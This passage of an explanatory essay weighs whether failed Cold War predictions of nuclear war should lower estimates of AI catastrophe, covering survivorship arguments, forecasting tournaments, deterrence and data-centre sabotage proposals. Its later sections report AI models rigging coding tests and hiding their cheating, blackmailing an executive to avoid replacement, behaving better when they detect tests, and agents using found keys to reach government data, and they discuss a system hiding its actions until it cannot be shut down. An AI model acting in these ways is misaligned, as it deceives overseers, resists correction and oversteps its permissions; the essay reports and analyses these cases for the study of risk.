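| 33% | 1% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 87% | 5% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 6.6% |

The AI figure depends most on how likely war was if the alarm was sound. Raising that chance from 33 to 99 percent cuts the figure from more than 9 percent to about 2. Lowering the chance of war under inflated alarm from 5 percent to 0.1 percent only moves the first result from 8.2 percent to 8.0. The listener gives AI catastrophe a 2 percent chance even if the alarm is inflated, so no amount of peace can push her estimate below that, and a sceptic who wants a lower figure has to argue about AI itself.

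The next input is the chance that the two groups share the trait, and it depends partly on the first input. The peace counts heavily only against people who were as confident as Morgenthau. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance is much less confident, which is a reason to doubt that she reasons as he did. A listener who takes the 99 percent row but sees only a one in ten chance that today's forecasters share the fault ends up at about 10 percent. That is higher than if she had taken the 50 percent row and put the chance of sharing at one in two. So a sceptic can't get a large effect just by quoting the most extreme nuclear forecasts. He must also show that people who give moderate odds on AI have the same weakness.

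The first input should be an estimate that a well-informed person could have made before the peace, but many modern estimates already take the peace into account. A listener who converted Hellman's 1 percent a year into 33 percent over forty years, entered that in the calculation and then updated on forty quiet years would count some of the same years twice.

The calculation also leaves out the argument that people can restrain AI as they restrained nuclear weapons. A listener who accepts that argument should start with a figure below 20 percent.

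### The survivorship effect

Some people reject this use of the record altogether. If the Cold War had killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice that Russell had been right, so survivors were bound to find a peaceful past, however dangerous it was. *Memetic Judo #1* uses this bias, called the survivorship effect, to defend warnings about AI, arguing that humanity can go extinct only once.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias could be. They were mainly interested in natural disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces in the ground. In their simplest model, *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives one. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

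*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, this comes to one in eleven, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their history. The ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

Nuclear war differs because *Q* is probably close to one. In a 2008 survey that Rethink Priorities cites, experts' estimates implied a 0.39 percent annual chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people and a 0.011 percent annual chance of one that causes extinction. If those figures are roughly right, about one such war in thirty-five would leave no survivors, so *Q* is about 97 percent. With *P* at 50 percent, the true chance is only 1.02 times the chance inferred from the record. In the listener's first calculation,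 correcting for the effect raises her credence in AI catastrophe from 8.2 to 8.3 percent. If every nuclear war would have killed everyone, the same correction would cancel the evidence entirely and return her credence to 11 percent.

A defender of the effect can reply that we should count people, not just worlds, because a nuclear exchange would leave fewer people for the questioner to be. One reader raises this argument, without accepting it, in the comments on *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a blog post that rejects the survivorship explanation. If a war would have halved the number of people alive to ask the question, setting *Q* to 50 percent would bring the listener's figure to about 9.3 percent. Even then, the peace would keep about three fifths of its original effect.

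The absence of smaller nuclear wars is also a problem for the survivorship explanation. *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that a war could have destroyed most of the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere lived on. Those people would be alive to observe it, so survivorship can't explain why we see no such war in our past. If nuclear war had been very likely and usually left survivors, most people asking about it today should be living in the aftermath of one.

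### Why survival may count after all

Several writers think the survivorship effect is a mistake even for extinction. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that what a person should believe depends on the evidence she has, not on whether she could have had different evidence. He imagines a historian on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. If she learns that Earth has gone a very long time without a fatal eruption, she should conclude that such eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence about Earth's past, so they should conclude the same, even though they would not be here if one had happened.

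The opposing intuition comes from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Such a net catches only big fish, so the fisherman can't learn from the catch how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If the fisherman knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, he thinks the fact that anyone is alive to look at the record is evidence that the danger was low.

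Thomas accepts the figure of 5.5 but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, of a kind that kills everyone nine times in ten. The few survivors would typically find about that many if the chance of an eruption in each period were 50 percent, but a world that dangerous would almost never last eleven periods. Surviving eleven periods with exactly one eruption is about seventy times more probable if the chance per period is one in eleven than if it is one in two. The survivors should therefore estimate the chance per period at close to the one in eleven they observed.

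*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely at first. It then considers two standard theories of how people should reason from their own existence. Under one, a person should think of herself as a random member of whichever world is real. Under the other, she should also treat worlds with more people as more likely to be hers. The theories disagree about many things, but in this model both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk after survival. That is the ratio between a 90 percent and a 1 percent chance of survival, which is what someone would get by ignoring the survivorship effect.

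*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* objects more bluntly that if our existence explains the peace, it also explains every other known fact, and so explains nothing. For example, King George VI had five siblings, and nobody could exist knowing this in a world where he had six, so our existence would also explain the size of the royal family. This objection is less persuasive, because a nuclear war would have changed how many people were alive to wonder about it, while a seventh royal child would not. But it does show that "otherwise we wouldn't be here" doesn't identify what caused the peace, which anyone who wants to learn from the Cold War needs to know.

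Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed choice about when people should match their credences to known chances. Still, the replies seem stronger than the original claim, and the dispute makes little difference for a war that leaves survivors.

Whether Thomas is right matters more for AI, because some AI catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. If Thomas is wrong, people can learn nothing from the fact that no machine has yet killed everyone. This problem doesn't apply to a permanent loss of control that people survive, since they would know it had happened. Even if Thomas is right, the years without AI catastrophe are weak evidence so far, because in most of them nobody had built a system that could have caused one.

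## Whose alarm counts as expert

The failed predictions of nuclear war are stronger evidence against predictions of AI catastrophe if the people who warn about AI share the nuclear forecasters' faults. Sceptics tend to assume that they do because experts were alarmed in both cases, but of the best-known nuclear forecasters, only Morgenthau and Kahn studied war and strategy for a living. The members of the Emergency Committee knew as much about atomic bombs as anyone alive, but they couldn't work out from that knowledge whether anyone would use one.

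### Knowing the bomb and knowing the odds of war

The Committee's record is good on the bomb but poor on politics. Its members said that other nations could work out the secret, and the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949. They also said that bombs would become more destructive, and by 1954 the United States had tested one about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But their claim that only international control and an end to war would solve the problem was about politics. Their training in physics helped them predict what bombs could do, but it gave them no special knowledge of how likely governments were to use them.

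American government forecasters underrated Soviet engineering and overrated Soviet aggression. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarizes a study of these mistakes by the historian Matthew Connelly and nine of his students. American intelligence badly underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its first bomb. Strategists then tried to work out when Soviet leaders would feel strong enough for a surprise attack. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, put that moment only eight months away. When the Soviet archives opened, scholars learned that the Soviet Union had never planned such an attack and had expected the Americans to strike first.

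Connelly's team still thinks forecasting helped to keep the peace, and it has some evidence for this. In 1953 President Eisenhower had three teams present rival strategies, listened for a day, and largely ruled out the preventive war that many strategists wanted. Officials in the Kennedy administration acted out a crisis over Berlin and realized they would not go to war for the city. These exercises seem to have changed minds, but they took place inside the government, so they are little evidence that public warnings like Russell's had the same effect. Alarm also made some officials more dangerous. Vandenberg and others talked of attacking the Soviet Union first.

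Forecasting whether people will lose control of AI takes both technical and political knowledge, because the outcome depends on what the system will do and on whether people will stop it in time.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech (and is not the John Mueller who collects failed forecasts), thinks computer scientists have strayed outside their field. In a Georgia Tech announcement of his research, he says they "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He believes they focus on how AI works and are so overwhelmed by its success that they neglect its social and historical context.

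Mueller's argument is strong where the forecast is about people. A programmer probably knows less than a historian of industry about whether companies will slow down, whether regulators will step in and how much control customers will hand over. But predicting whether a trained system will do what its developers intended requires studying how such systems learn and behave. Mueller himself can't be confident that AI poses no threat to humanity's existence unless he thinks either that very capable systems will obey or that people could always stop one that didn't, and both claims are partly technical.

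Loss of control is a technical question, but nobody has a tested theory of how a system more capable than any yet built will behave after training, so AI researchers extrapolate from weaker systems. The physicists of 1946 could calculate a bomb's blast from a tested theory and compare the result with three explosions over land or cities. AI researchers therefore deserve more trust about loss of control than the physicists deserved about the odds of war, but much less than the physicists deserved about the bomb.

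### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Very few studies have checked whether experts can predict events decades ahead. One is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, which scores predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected during and just after the Cold War. In 1988 and again in 1997, he asked people how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within five, ten and twenty-five years. In 1997 he also asked about forty possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

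Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had made the subject a large part of their careers, and the others were well-educated generalists. Each forecast was scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90 percent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

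| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Experts' average score | Generalists' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The experts forecast new nuclear powers more accurately than the generalists did. They also beat a formula that gave every country the base rate, by wide margins at ten and twenty-five years, even though the formula used the actual rate, which nobody could have known in advance. In forecasts about borders, both groups beat the base rate, but the experts were no more accurate than the generalists.

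The researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that made their work important. Both experts and generalists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the experts did so less. When forecasters gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of getting nuclear weapons, the experts were wrong 23 percent of the time and the generalists 45 percent. Forecasts of border changes were, if anything, too low. Pinker's suspicion that forecasters lean towards alarm therefore fits the nuclear forecasts but not the border forecasts.

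Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons because building a bomb relies on well-defined engineering principles, whereas border changes follow no equally firm principles. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The participant had considered national pride and economic sanctions as well as reactors. If AI is similar, the best judges of it will know both how the systems work and how companies and governments behave, and people may overrate a distinguished career in only one of these areas.

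In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war, and the experts were less alarmed than the generalists. On average, the experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within twenty-five, while the generalists put it at 13 and 18 percent. No one used one, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same figures for fifty and a hundred years, and the researchers point out that a single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. We have only one history to check the forecasts against, so the result can't show that the experts understood the danger better.

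All of this evidence comes from very few people. Thirteen took part in 1988, including four experts on nuclear weapons, and thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven experts. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percent, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, but AI is developing quickly.

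### The 2022 tournament

In a larger study, the same people estimated the risks of both nuclear war and AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants gave probabilities, argued in teams and could then revise their estimates. The table shows the median probabilities they gave for extinction by 2100. The organizers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

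| Cause | Experts on that cause | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. Both facts suggest that much of the gap comes from a general difference in outlook, or in who took part, rather than from anything AI experts know about AI. This gives some support to the sceptics' view that alarm about the two technologies has a common source. But it doesn't show which group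 is mistaken, since superforecasters could be too calm about everything.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period (4 percent against 2.13 percent). If these medians are comparable, they thought roughly one in six AI catastrophes would cause extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes.

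The experts were an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing human extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, and only thirteen nuclear specialists estimated the risk of nuclear extinction. The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The researchers did not run the same test on the experts.

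Participants argued for four months, with prizes for being persuasive, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if people were weighing evidence impartially. They think participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more the longer it would be before anyone could prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. A sceptic can reasonably say that Russell did the same in 1963, when he gave odds on a date thirty-seven years away that he would have had to live to 128 to see. The finding is also compatible with the worried people being right, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to predict anything dramatic for 2024.

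By 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. They had forecast results on three benchmarks, which test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The Olympiad result, in July 2025, surprised the superforecasters most. They had given it a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent.

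The experts' advantage did not extend to clean hydrogen, which both groups expected to become cheaper than it did. The experts predicted a 2024 price of 3.50 dollars a kilogram and the superforecasters predicted 4.50, but the actual price was 7.50. Perhaps specialists expect their own field to advance quickly, which would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended existing trends. The most accurate forecasters also did not favor any particular view about extinction, so the scores can't show which group is right about it.

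More recent scoring of forecasts of AI progress found the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

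Forecasters can be right about how fast AI will progress and wrong about how dangerous it will be, although the first question bears on the second. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel whose experts include economists as well as computer scientists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026, including estimates of the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put that chance at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Anyone who agrees that faster progress raises the risk, and who gave a low estimate in 2022 because capable AI seemed far off, should have raised it by now. Superforecasters are not always less worried than the experts. They gave a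 70 percent chance that AI will cause at least fifty deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage in one event by 2050, while the experts gave 62 percent.

### Why AI experts disagree

AI experts disagree about the technology itself, whereas the physicists who built the bomb largely agreed about what it would do and argued about politics. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, while the other sees future systems as agents that will develop a drive to preserve themselves. In the whole sample, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced systems.

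Forty-three percent of the sample thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, yet 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Counting experts as either worried or unworried would leave out this sensible position.

Field also asked about ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, which contradicts the paper's own table. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that AI safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better.

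That may be right, but worry could also come first and lead people to read about safety, just as astrologers know the vocabulary of astrology better than astronomers do. The survey can't separate these explanations. It is also a weak guide to how common each view is, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten of those who replied were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme Field belonged to.

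Larger surveys at least show that the alarm is not confined to a few famous names. Field reports that the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published machine-learning papers, and about 40 percent gave more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Some specialists have also grown more worried as the systems improved. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI do what people intend, as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's warning gives no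 probability or date, so it will be as hard to score as most of the Cold War warnings.

### Alarm and forecast

Wanting something to slow down is not a forecast, and neither is the Doomsday Clock, the best-known measure of nuclear fear. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by physicists who had worked on the bomb, printed the clock on its cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that time because it looked good. The Bulletin has moved the hands many times since, and in January 2026 it set them at 85 seconds to midnight.

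The Doomsday Clock was designed as a warning, so a sceptic is wrong to count its almost eighty years near midnight as almost eighty years of failed prediction. The clock gives no probability and no deadline, and nobody has said what a minute stands for, so no event can show it to have been right or wrong. In October 1962, when the danger of nuclear war was probably at its highest, it stood at seven minutes to midnight, as it had two years before. The 2026 setting is about five times closer to midnight than the 1947 one, but the two don't measure the same thing, because the clock's keepers now also take account of climate change, biological threats and AI.

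How far to trust a warning depends partly on its purpose. The atomic scientists had no product to sell, but they wanted international control of atomic energy, and public fear was their best means of getting it, so they had a reason to describe the danger as starkly as they could. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a team in the 2022 tournament saw a similar problem in research on nuclear winter. Most of it seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but the team found it hard to tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the reverse. Likewise, many AI safety researchers would lose their jobs if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but many of them chose those jobs because they already thought it was real. In the small study of 1988 and 1997, specialists exaggerated less than generalists, which is a reason not to assume that such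 a stake decides what people say.

Some Cold War forecasters gained directly from alarm. The Wilson Quarterly describes how the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, won control of the national plan for nuclear war in 1960. The command's computer simulations then showed new weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers.

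AI companies' interests are harder to judge. A bomber command could ask for money to meet a threat from Moscow, whereas an AI company that warns of extinction is warning about its own products. The warning can still be good for business, because it makes the technology sound powerful, and a company that seems to take the danger seriously may look like the safest one to buy from or invest in. It may also lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it gives governments a reason to restrict the company and customers a reason to stay away, so a purely selfish executive might well keep quiet.

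The best-known example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts this figure with its expert panel's 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. But it describes Amodei's figure as an estimate of human extinction, which is narrower than what he said. The gap looks smaller with his original wording, because AI could go very badly without killing a tenth of humanity. Amodei sees his company's unreleased systems before outsiders do, and people in his position have predicted AI's abilities fairly well. That gives him some authority on how soon very capable systems will arrive, but much less on whether governments and rival companies will handle them well.

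## Deliberate state adversaries and autonomous systems

How well governments and companies handle very capable AI depends partly on whether the things that prevented nuclear war would also work on AI. If they wouldn't, the absence of nuclear war is a poor reason to expect people to restrain AI, although today's forecasters may still be exaggerating the danger.

### Fear of retaliation

The usual explanation of the peace is deterrence. Soviet leaders considering a surprise attack in 1970 would have known that the Americans could see where the missiles came from, and that enough American submarines would survive to destroy Soviet cities in return. They wanted to stay alive and in power, so they had nothing to gain by attacking. American leaders faced the same calculation.

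MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing some line, and the side making the threat must be able to state that line clearly and see when someone crosses it. That side must also have the power to respond and seem willing to do so. The response must harm the offender more than the offender would gain from the act, and the offender must weigh harms against benefits.

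A large nuclear attack fits these conditions unusually well, since no state can launch a thousand missiles gradually or in secret. The doubtful condition was willingness to retaliate, which neither side tested with an attack. A president whose country was already destroyed would gain nothing by striking back.

Deterrence is poorly suited to an AI system that has escaped human control. The obvious threat is to switch the system off, but it may be indifferent to that, or may be running in so many places that losing one copy matters little. If it does need to keep running to reach its goal, the threat gives it a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off, but also a reason to hide what it is doing until they can't. Soviet leaders could not count on ever being safe from American submarines, whereas a system that plans better than people might reasonably expect to become safe from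 shutdown.

Governments can still deter the people who build such systems with fines, prison or harsher punishments. But threats work best on people who know they are about to break the rules. A company that believes its new model is safe will release it, although heavy penalties might make the company check more carefully first.

### A war that nobody wanted

John Mueller thinks deterrence gets credit for stopping attacks that nobody was planning. In an essay on the Cato Institute's website, he argues that the Second World War had already taught the great powers to avoid another, and that Moscow hoped to spread communism by revolution and subversion. The historian Vojtech Mastny found that the Soviet alliance's war plans all assumed NATO would attack first. George Kennan, who devised America's policy of containing the Soviet Union, said in 1987 that Soviet leaders would not have invaded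 Western Europe even if nuclear weapons had not existed. Mueller adds that nuclear weapons deterred poorly when somebody did want to fight. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982.

The evidence about Soviet plans is strong, but it comes from a period when both sides had nuclear weapons, so it can't show what Moscow would have planned without them. Still, if Mueller is even partly right, the forecasters' main mistake was about motive. He says they inferred "desperate intent from apparent capacity".

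Hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe either, so Mueller's explanation may carry over to AI better than deterrence does, but only for catastrophes that someone would have to choose. A government that set out to kill most of humanity with AI would be at least as strange as one that wanted a third world war. But people could lose control of an AI system while everyone involved was trying to keep it, just as ships run aground every year although no captain wants them to.

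### People who could refuse

A nuclear war would also have needed many people to act. Officers had to report an attack, leaders had to order a response, and crews had to fire. In several near misses, someone in one of these roles held back. Parke (2023), who campaigns for nuclear disarmament, credits people who trusted their own judgement over information from machines, and fears that if AI takes over some of these roles, nobody will stop the next launch.

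If every officer in that chain had doubted the warning and done nothing, there would have been no war. People also make the important decisions about AI, such as whether to start a training run, release a model or give it access to a company's computers. But a model working as an agent (a system that carries out a long task by itself) takes many steps between human decisions, and it continues if people do nothing.

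Developers can reverse this with a rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI adopted in August. Automated monitors alert staff within thirty minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another thirty that the alarm is false, so doubt leads to a pause. But a company loses expensive computing time whenever it pauses, so its staff may be tempted to explain alarms away, whereas Petrov could act on his doubts without loss to anyone. A fast system could also do a lot in the hour that the rule allows before a pause.

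### Built to help

States built nuclear weapons to destroy cities, whereas companies build AI to write software, answer questions and do office work. This difference does favour AI, because an arsenal can kill millions while working exactly as its makers intended, but AI would have to go badly wrong or be used by people who mean harm. A sceptic can also accuse people who fear AI of Mueller's error, since they infer what a system will want to do from what it could do.

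Pinker's distinction between intelligence and dominance is an argument of this kind. He separately addresses the fear that an AI might harm people as a side effect of pursuing a goal they gave it. He thinks this would require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it causes havoc by misunderstanding its instructions.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand what its developers want and still not do it. Suppose a school pays its teachers according to their pupils' exam results. A teacher who slips the answers to the class knows that the school wanted better teaching, but is paid for the results. Developers similarly train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and it learns to do whatever earned the reward. If the scoring poorly matches what they meant, a more intelligent model may just be better at exploiting the gap.

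The companies have seen this on a small scale in their own research. In 2025 OpenAI reported that models learning to write code sometimes rigged the tests instead of solving the problem. When researchers penalized them for writing down a plan to cheat, they often went on cheating without writing it down. The same year Anthropic put models from several companies into invented office scenarios, and some tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. Both companies have also found that models can sometimes recognize a test. Engineers do test systems before relying on them, as Pinker said they would, but the results are less reassuring because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

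By 2026 there were examples outside the laboratory. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to reach Department of Education data. Other agents collected public information from the financial regulator's website and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

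These agents did unwanted things in pursuit of a task, which is all the reply to Pinker requires. None of them was trying to rule the world, and the government agencies said no private information had leaked. It is much harder to say whether such behaviour could grow into a loss of control. The researchers designed the office scenarios to leave the models few other options, and developers can train against faults they have found.

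People who take the danger seriously disagree about this too. Amodei thinks pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that a powerful system will pursue only one narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of Amodei's views, replies that this is "a carefully argued conclusion". The dispute matters because a system with many loosely held aims, as most people have, has less reason to override its makers than one with a single aim. Rigged tests and stray internet posts are compatible with either kind of system.

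### Accidents, misuse and nuclear winter

The Cold War also carried a risk of harm that no state would have chosen, so the contrast between states that choose and machines that don't is too simple. Snow expected bombs to go off through accident, folly or madness. Deterrence does little to prevent an accident and can make one more likely, because each side has to keep weapons ready to fire. The nuclear record therefore includes some experience with unintended harm, and people on the whole handled it well, which supports the sceptic. But nuclear accidents could start in only a small number of places, where the armed forces had trained people to deal with them, whereas AI agents already work in thousands of ordinary offices.

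States can also misuse AI on purpose. Deterrence works much as it always has in these cases, because a government that attacks another with AI can still lose its own cities in retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is making people more likely to launch nuclear missiles, though no machine is about to launch them itself.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford say they think comparing AI to nuclear war is a mistake. They compare it to nuclear winter, in which the damage spreads unpredictably from one global system to another. Their examples for AI are disinformation, political polarization and fake media that wear away a shared sense of reality. They warn that treating AI as a sudden, total threat could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear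 arms race so dangerous.

The comparison shows a weakness in any plan that depends on stopping a single decisive act. If harm builds up from millions of small uses, nobody is in Petrov's position to stop it. But nuclear winter would begin with a nuclear war, so preventing the war would prevent the winter, whereas slow social damage from AI has no single starting point. The harms in the comparison's examples are also far from extinction or a permanent loss of control, and someone would have to explain how they could lead to either.

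### Threatening each other's data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the most ambitious attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

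The reasoning behind MAIM is that a government would fear a rival close to superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either would be intolerable, so the government would sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none tries to build superintelligence. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Because MAIM deters governments before an uncontrollable system exists, it avoids the problem of deterring a machine.

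Most critics object that nobody can tell when to carry out the threat of sabotage. MIRI points out that AI improves gradually and across the board, so a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and no single step stands out the way a missile launch does. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States attacks, mistaking the stockpile for a rush to build superintelligence.

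The threat may also be too weak. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. A government that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, may accept some delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that sabotage would slow AI rather than halt it, and warns that if companies learn to protect their projects from cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will be left. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that it may be hard to identify the saboteur or to retaliate.

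Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the last objection judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, but MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, and sabotage can do that even if nobody knows who carried it out. They hope only that MAIM will give states some years to reach an agreement they can verify. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines, pointing out that American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

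Mueller's objection to nuclear deterrence also applies to that example, because perhaps nobody has wanted to take down the grid. MAIM is also less stable than the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on, because it relies on prevention rather than revenge. Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could disarm the other, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM each side must be able to cripple the other's project, and the best time to do so is early, when the evidence is weakest.

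Two proposals from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, are closer to what kept the Cold War stable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's sudden advances. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. A country that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to start a war to prevent that lead, much as a country whose missile submarines were safe from attack had less reason to launch at the first alarm. But resilience against a rival country is little help against an AI system that neither country controls.

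### Uranium and chips

Governments restrained nuclear weapons partly by controlling what goes into them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the same way, by tracking where they are and preventing smuggling.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Civilian demand for it | Mostly reactors | Computing of every kind |
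| Main builders | Governments | Private companies |
| Copying the finished product | Impossible without more material | As easy as copying a file |
| What outsiders can see | Test explosions, large plants, missile silos | Data centres, but not what they are running |
| Agreements between the main rivals | Limits on tests (1963) and missile defences (1972) | A promise to share information about dangers (2026) |

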